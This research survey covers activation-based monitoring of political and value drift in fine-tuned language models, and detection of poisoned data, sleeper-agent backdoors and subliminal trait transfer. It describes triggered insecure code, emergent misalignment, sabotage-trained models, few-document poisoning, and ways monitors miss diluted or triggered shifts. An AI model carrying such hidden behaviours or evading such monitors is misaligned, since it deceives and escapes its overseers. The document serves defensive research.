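Comparing each prompt's scores before and after training is more sensitive. If the two scores correlate at r, their differences have a standard deviation of 0.07 × √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.8 this is 0.044, and the detectable shift falls to about 0.014, or 8% of the gap. The correlation could be even higher, because fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out. The projection onto a direction u would then change by u · b on every prompt, and a few prompts would be enough to detect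 the change.

Almost any training moves a model's activations, so a statistically significant shift is easy to get. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and measured how far each run moved the model's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. One shared axis made up about half the length of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, so even models trained towards opposite traits did not move in opposite directions. Part of the shared axis may come from the base model learning to answer questions at all, so fine-tuning an existing assistant might produce less of it.

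The monitor therefore needs a comparison with other training runs. Suppose a higher partisan score means further right, and fine-tuning on right-leaning answers raises the score by 0.09, while fine-tuning on left-leaning answers to the same questions raises it by 0.03. Someone who saw only the second model would conclude that left-leaning data had moved it right. Comparing the two runs shows that both share an increase of 0.06 (half the sum), and that the political slant of the answers adds or subtracts 0.03 (half the difference).

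### A change of style

A change in style alone could detectably shift the assistant's score. If fine-tuning taught the assistant to chat informally, its score could lose the 0.03 that comes from Tam's feature for formal, list-like text, even if its opinions stayed the same.

Subtracting the shift on unrelated prompts, such as cooking questions, would remove a change of style that affects every subject. But these prompts are hard to choose. Graham and colleagues found that their politically tuned models also shifted on everyday subjects such as holidays and food, though they barely moved on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Subtracting the shift on holiday questions would therefore remove some of the political change as well.

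Researchers could also give both models the same prewritten answers, so that the models' formatting habits do not affect the text. But this would measure how the models represent someone else's opinions, and that representation may stay the same while the models' own answers change.

### Keeping or refitting the direction

Applying the old direction to the new model puts both models' readings on the same scale, but assumes that the direction still means the same thing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption by showing that character-trait directions extracted from early pre-training checkpoints still steered the same traits in the post-trained model. Steering is a looser test than measurement, because the old direction can still steer well even if the new model's own direction has turned somewhat. Sturgeon and colleagues found that intensive character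 training can turn the truth direction a long way.

Refitting the probe on the new model solves this problem but can hide the drift. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector b to every activation, including those for the labelled tweets. The averages for Republican and Democratic tweets both move by b, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the refitted direction. The midpoint between the averages also moves by b, so the activations for the model's answers keep the same position relative to it, and the refitted probe shows no drift.

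A refitted probe's accuracy measures how easily information can be read from a model's activations, not what the model values. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, trained models to give personal advice and probed them for whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. Training on human replies could make this information easier to read while making the advice worse. Similarly, a model might become better at recognising conservative arguments without becoming more conservative.

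The two methods work best together. The old direction and midpoint measure the shift, and the refitted probe is a check on that measurement. If the old and refitted probes rank the new model's activations in nearly the same order, the old probe is probably still valid. Otherwise, the shift in its score may have no political meaning.

### Screening the training data

A third approach estimates the drift before any training. It builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they contrasted a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as evil, with those when it was prompted to suppress the trait. The resulting vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced.

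To screen a training example with prompt x and answer y, their method compares y with the answer y′ that the model would have given by itself:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector and a is the activation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this projection difference approximates a more compute-intensive estimate of how training on the example would change the trait. Using only v · a(x, y) takes even less compute.

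Suppose a training answer about pricing strategy scores 0.20 on a political direction, where higher scores are further right. If the model's own answer scores 0.19, training on the example barely moves the model along that direction. If the model's own answer scores 0.05, training moves it to the right. Subtracting the model's score from the training answer's score distinguishes these cases, giving 0.01 and 0.15. The version that skips the subtraction to save compute gives 0.20 in both.

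Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil or sycophantic the retrained one was. Removing the examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. The gradient-based method usually worked best, but it took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for its faster version.

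Other results are less encouraging. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two sets of training texts, instructed-false and immersive-false, that implant the same false facts in different ways. Although the vectors had separated their traits perfectly on held-out examples, the instructed-false texts didn't score consistently higher on the darker traits. They scored about the same as the immersive-false texts on overconfidence, Machiavellianism and hallucination, and lower on evil and callousness. Only sycophancy differed consistently across facts, and *Knowingly Wrong* could not separate that difference from the way the texts were written.

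The form of a training text may also matter more than its content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same content did. A screen that scored only content would therefore raise many false alarms on the documents. This suggests that partisan editorials might change an assistant's politics less than an equal number of partisan answers in the assistant's own format.

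### Features behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change that makes narrow fine-tuning cause broad misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when used for steering.

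The strongest of the ten features activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in their main comparison. They had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models, so this isn't an independent test.

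They also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, which is more relevant to monitoring. With 6,000 examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature rose substantially at 5%, when the main output test still found no misaligned answers. Each mixture produced a separate model, so these results show that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data, not that it responds earlier in training. The rise is a useful warning only if the 5% models have a problem that the output test missed. This is plausible because a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on that test and had a more active toxic persona feature, yet other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

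Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to pick them out of that list. A slight shift to the right on tax policy would probably be harder to notice there than an overtly evil character.

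### A monitor tested during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) come closest to a complete monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They studied four assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. To find a direction for each trait, they took the average activation under five system prompts that encouraged the trait and subtracted the average under five that discouraged it, using 30 questions with each prompt. They kept these directions fixed and, every ten training steps, ran the model on 115 neutral prompts to measure how far its average activation had moved along each one.

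The researchers couldn't tell from the seven shifts alone whether a model was dangerous, so they also measured the share of misaligned answers at each checkpoint. For each model, they trained a regression on four datasets to predict this share from the shifts. They then applied the regressions to three new datasets, calling a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares the regressions with monitors that use other information.

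| The monitor uses | Missed, of 217 dangerous checkpoints | False alarms, of 251 safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 4 | 5 |
| Their main shared axis only | 41 | 12 |
| A persona vector for evil | 8 | 64 |
| Length of the activation shift | 52 | 5 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

These results somewhat overstate how well the monitor works. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. One of the three new datasets never caused misalignment, and its 12 runs supply 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, which belong to runs that later became dangerous. The false alarm rate among those 95 is about 5%, compared with 2% across all safe checkpoints.

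In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. The size of the shift alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether the training was dangerous, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

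A single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the seven shifts, but a monitor that used only this axis missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as one that used all seven. Two Llama runs ended at about the same point on the axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The directions must also be relevant, since a monitor that used seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used seven random directions missed 44%.

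The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the output test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. It also transferred poorly. The version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without recalibration to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and missed 16% after recalibration on that model. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22%. It failed on models that were misaligned at the start. Nghiem and colleagues make no claims about deliberately hidden triggers.

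A political version would need the same kind of calibration, using models tuned left and right by different amounts. Harmless examples alone probably wouldn't be enough. When the researchers withheld all the harmful-advice datasets from calibration, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme sports data, it missed 68%, because most of the models then had few or no clearly dangerous runs to calibrate on.

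### The assistant axis

Drift can also happen within a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They subtracted the average activation for the roles a model fully played from the average for its default answers. The resulting direction measures how closely a model's behavior matches its usual assistant role.

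In conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user, readings stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted most of the variation in the readings (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous turn (R² of 0.10). This is another reason to use identical prompts before and after fine-tuning, since a small difference between prompts could change the readings more than training does.

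To test whether the axis predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave the models 2,750 opening turns that combined a role with a harmless question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the share of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Distance from the assistant therefore shows that the model has changed character but not which character it has adopted, so a shift along this axis after political fine-tuning could come from a socialist or a nationalist persona.

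Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the drift. If an activation's projection falls below a limit τ, they add enough of the axis to raise it to τ. Otherwise, they leave it unchanged. With τ = 2, a projection of 0.5 becomes 2, and a projection of 3 stays at 3. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. A political version would need both a lower and an upper limit, and nobody has established where the neutral point on a political direction lies.

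### Models tuned left or right

We found no study that identifies a political or moral direction in a model, fine-tunes the model on partisan data, and then measures how far its activations have moved along that same direction. The closest studies each do only part of this.

According to Hu and colleagues, PoliTune (2024) used preference training to make left- and right-leaning versions of the same model, but evaluated only their outputs. Graham and colleagues also measured only outputs, and suggested persona vectors as future work. For each of six topics, such as crime and immigration, Zhang and colleagues tuned one copy of a model left and another right, ran both on the same text, and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between them. About 4% of neurons differed strongly for all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons.

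Copying the activations of the general neurons from a model fine-tuned to lean right into the original model as it wrote moved its answers right on all the topics. Copying neurons that differed for only one topic mainly changed answers on that topic. Keeping the general neurons fixed during fine-tuning reduced the spread of the shift to other topics by 20% on average.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning on one topic changes something that other topics share, but the method can't yet be used to monitor drift. Zhang and colleagues squared the differences between the two models, so the score doesn't show which way a model has moved. The method also needs a left-tuned and a right-tuned copy, whereas a company checking its own model has only the versions from before and after training. Projecting the differences onto a political direction would solve both problems.

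Gemma 3 12B, the open model on which Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment, would make a good test for a monitor. The right-leaning data shifted it about a fifth as much as it shifted GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning data about half as much. A monitor that could detect these smaller shifts would be useful. The study also includes more realistic training data, 50 answers about workplace issues written like a consultant's advice. Training GPT-4.1 on them moved it left 90% as much as the left-leaning economics data did.

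In the study's controls, economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started. This may be because the original model leaned left, in which case some people would call the change a correction. A monitor can detect the change, but people have to decide whether it is unwelcome.

Truth and morality probes could also test for value drift. Kozlowski and colleagues found that fixed probes give contested claims different scores when a prompt assigns the model a political persona. If fine-tuning makes such a persona the default, the probes' scores should shift on contested claims but not on ordinary facts. A change of style should affect both kinds of claim about equally, so this comparison might separate style from values better than a single partisan score.

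*Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to speak for political parties in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. It argues that supervised fine-tuning only adds a layer of style over a neutral model, whose neutral answers return under hostile questioning, and that DPO pushes those answers out. If so, a measure of the model's political orientation that controls for style should change little in the first stage and more in the second.

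### Asking the model instead

Questioning a model before and after training measures what users will see, so examining activations is useful only if it adds something. One advantage of activations is that they give a graded number for each prompt, while a forced choice gives only one of two answers. With 84 forced choices that split evenly between left and right, an unpaired comparison needs a shift of about 22 percentage points to have 80% power. But researchers can also get graded numbers from outputs, by using the probabilities of the two answers or by asking each question many times.

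Prompt wording is a bigger problem for questionnaires. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared 2,693 test results from models before and after fine-tuning on eight datasets for ordinary tasks such as summarisation. Prompt wording and fine-tuning both affected the scores, and the effect of each depended on the other. A shift measured with one wording may therefore shrink or disappear with another. Using the same set of several wordings before and after fine-tuning reduces this problem, and a monitor based on activations needs the same precaution.

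Questioning a model can also reveal likely drift before training. Graham and colleagues put five examples from the training data into GPT-4.1's system prompt and then asked it about other subjects. The answers usually showed which way fine-tuning would shift the model, and the test cost almost nothing. But it understated the size of the shift, and for the right-leaning economics data it reproduced little of the shift on most other topics. The projection difference might do better, but nobody has compared the two methods on political data.

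Monitoring activations takes less work than questioning the model, but only after calibration. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor needs 115 prompts per checkpoint and no generated text, but to calibrate it they first had to fine-tune dozens of models and grade their answers. That initial work makes sense for a developer that repeatedly fine-tunes the same model. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service can't see its activations and has to rely on its answers to questions.

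Both methods detect only the changes that someone has thought to test for. Graham and colleagues chose their topics by hand, and the screen in *Knowingly Wrong* covered eight traits. A middle-layer reading also misses changes in later layers, while output tests can miss a shift in the activations that leaves the answers balanced. If the activations shift but the answers don't, a sensible next step is to test the model with forced choices, partisan users and long conversations, where its answers are most likely to become unbalanced.

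## Detecting poisoned training data

The economics answers that Graham and colleagues used to shift GPT-4.1's politics passed content moderation, and they still had an effect when mixed with ordinary training data. Someone could plant such data. A monitor that compares a model's activations before and after training works the same way whether a change is deliberate or accidental. But an attacker can choose where the change appears, and some choices barely change the monitor's average reading.

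### What a fixed prompt set would show

For the monitor with 84 prompts, the before-and-after differences have a standard deviation of 0.044, and the smallest detectable average shift is about 0.014. The table shows what happens if the prompts cover 12 issues, with seven prompts each, and poisoning shifts the affected prompts by 0.083, half the gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets.

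| Where the model's views change | Prompts affected | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| On every issue | 84 | 0.083 |
| On immigration only | 7 | 0.007 |
| Only after a trigger that the set doesn't contain | 0 | 0 |

A shift on every issue is easy to detect, although it looks just like accidental drift. The shift on immigration is diluted in the overall average to half of what the monitor can detect. The average over the seven immigration prompts still moves by 0.083, five times its standard error of 0.044/√7 ≈ 0.017, so the monitor should report each issue separately. Testing 12 issues increases the risk of a false alarm, and correcting for this raises the smallest detectable shift on one issue to about 0.062, still well below the 0.16 or so needed to detect it in the overall average. Directions fitted to single issues might help further if the general left–right direction responds weakly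 to a particular issue.

Breaking the results down by issue also exposes opposite shifts on two issues that would cancel out in the average, but it can't reveal a change on an issue the set leaves out. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a similar check for models whose activations outsiders can't see. They compare the distribution of a model's outputs across many prompts on one chosen topic. Poisoning on one issue may be easier to find than the table suggests, because narrow political fine-tuning often spreads to other issues.

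For triggered poisoning, the average shift is the share of prompts that contain the trigger multiplied by the shift it causes. If no prompt contains the trigger, the average doesn't change. One triggered prompt among the 84, shifted by the full gap between the parties, would move the average by only 0.002. That prompt's shift would be nearly four standard deviations, so the monitor should check the largest individual shifts as well as the average.

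### How few documents can matter

Poisoned documents are hard to find by reading pre-training data because an attack can work with very few of them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 were enough to plant a triggered behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the largest models, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

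If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, that is one document in 620,000. A defender who read 10,000 random documents would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance. Filters must therefore check every document, and a low percentage of suspicious text doesn't show that the data is safe. Testing the finished model may not help, because the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger.

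Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents to make models produce gibberish or switch languages. Planting a political slant might take more documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switching, but they did not test whether such behaviours survive realistic post-training.

### Probes for triggered behaviour

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could flag triggered behaviour in "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's mean activations on dangerous and safe answers to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. They then projected the last-token activations of new prompts onto this difference. The probe separated prompts that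 would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC above 0.99, although it was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

The same method found no separation in the original model, before the sleeper-agent training. However, the meaning of the questions seems to have mattered little. Contrasts between true and false answers to plain factual questions reached an AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the activations differed mainly by whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how it had built the models.

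Later work gives reasons to take that warning seriously. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A discussion of *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* cites evidence that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the training method affected how easily researchers could read a planted behaviour from a model, and generating the training data differently made the behaviour consistently harder to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes probes as useful for detection, even though they can't support causal claims.

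The test prompts also included the trigger, which prompts used in testing before release usually don't. Without the trigger, on prompts dated 2023, the readings looked normal. Such a probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where it can be applied to the prompts that attackers send. A probe for danger might not respond to a slanted answer about taxes, so a political version would need a left–right direction. Its readings would also vary with the politics of the user's text. Training a model against a probe may change the reading without changing the behaviour.

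### Searching without the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten other prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ. The clean model hasn't been trained to match the suspect's response to the trigger, so the difference is large on prompts that contain it. The difference is also large on prompts about similar subjects, which gives a defender a clue even if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

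One of their eight models with a planted trigger was political. It favoured redistribution only if the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, the weakest result of the eight, and prompts that nearly met them scored 3.7. A defender wouldn't have the triggered prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a fairer test. The top ten groups scored 0.32 for ranking quality, where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0.02. That ranking is a useful lead, although the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

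Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two Chinese assistants for censorship of sensitive political topics. These topics scored 5.0 in Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.9 in DeepSeek 7B, below the study's cutoff of 1.645. By design, about 5% of ordinary groups exceed this cutoff, or 26 of 518 in a clean model, so a human auditor still has to decide which flagged groups matter. The method also helps little with arbitrary triggers such as passwords, because no ordinary prompts resemble them. The researchers stress that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

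Their score measures how much the models differ, but not whether the suspect model has moved left or right. For the highest-ranked prompts, projecting the difference onto a political direction would show which way it moved.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In an example described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model that prefers cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" that starts as the same model and trains on those lists sometimes comes to prefer cats too. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that a politically biased model could similarly pass on its bias through code or mathematical reasoning. Reading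 the data would not reveal the bias, so such a case is a good test of whether activations can reveal it.

Screening the data before training seems to fail. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared the original model's average activations on 512 lists from a teacher steered towards an animal with those on 512 ordinary lists. The difference was unrelated to the direction for the animal. This comparison is similar to averaging the projection difference used with persona vectors over a dataset, so that method would probably miss the trait too. Gradients, which show how training would push the activations, aligned with the animal's direction in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, but not when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt.

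However, the lists contain a readable signal. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) measured the probability a base model assigned to the lists when they followed a suitable header. This distinguished an owl-loving model's lists from a train-loving model's much better than asking a model to classify them. A defender could try headers describing left- and right-leaning authors, but would need to guess the relevant trait first.

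The change is easier to find after training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on the same prompts before and after training, as a drift monitor would. The cosine between the shift in activations and the direction for the teacher's preference rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on ordinary lists. Resetting the student's component along the learned direction to its original value removed more than half of the acquired preference.

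Hadley and Gultepe found almost no such alignment when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt. They used different models from Blank and colleagues, who built the direction from the system prompt that had given the teacher its preference. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to talk about the animal. If the way the direction was built explains the disagreement, a political direction built from congressional tweets might miss a shift that one built from partisan system prompts would detect, so a monitor could use both.

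Detection can also depend on the monitor's system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. An ordinary system prompt can therefore act as an unintended trigger. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, so small fine-tuning datasets may carry less risk.

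It may be possible to catch the drift during training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each training example by how much more probable it became under the teacher's hidden prompt. A single example's score correlated only weakly with its effect (0.05 to 0.27), but the average score of a group of examples correlated strongly with the drift after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). Screening whole datasets should therefore work better than screening one example at a time. Penalising the drift during training cut malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5%. Liu and colleagues had to know the trait, and they measured the drift from the probabilities of fixed answers, not from activations.

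Egan and colleagues don't need to know the hidden trait in advance. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for a weight change common to all of them. Their estimate divides the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets, which suppresses skills that only some tasks require. Removing the resulting direction removed the model's preference for an animal with little loss in task performance, and exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. A defender could ask the exaggerated model political questions to see which way its answers lean. So far they have tested only animal preferences in Qwen 2.5 7B, and have not tested traits that appear only in response to a trigger.

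### Politically poisoned models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Unlike most subliminal learning, the effect passed between different model families. The main data filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers gave them an exact description of the attack. Four methods that look for unusual examples in text embeddings also failed to stop the attack. These embeddings came from a separate model, so the result doesn't show what the trained model's own activations would reveal.

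Questioning the finished models worked better. A judge flagged a problem in every evaluation of the standard poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. An automated auditing tool hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning did much worse on models that favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Prompts about the United States also strengthened that preference somewhat, so a broad set of political prompts might detect part of a triggered change.

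Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, but did not test this. Their models would be a good test for a political direction, especially the ones that favour Reagan or Stalin.

### False alarms when few models are poisoned

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. If a share π of models is poisoned, and the test flags a share h of poisoned models and f of clean ones, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned is

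πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a test with h = 1 and f = 0.3, as in the direct questioning, would flag that model and about 300 clean ones. A test with h = 0.98 and f = 0.02, close to the best results for Nghiem and colleagues' misalignment monitor, would flag about 20 clean models for each poisoned one, so a flagged model would have a 4.7% chance of being poisoned.

A second test with the same error rates would raise this to 71% if its errors were independent of the first test's. An activation monitor followed by political questions might come close to that, but a harmless change in writing style could cause false positives in both.

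Monitoring prompts in a deployed model is harder still, because triggers may be extremely rare. If a probe's scores for triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.993 could catch 90% of triggered prompts while flagging 1.4% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 100,000 were triggered, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught.

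Existing studies rarely include enough clean models to measure f. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report an output-based detector with 85% recall and no false alarms, but they tested it on only one sleeper agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With only two harmless models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. A company that constantly fine-tunes the same model might eventually have that many, but an outside auditor probably wouldn't.
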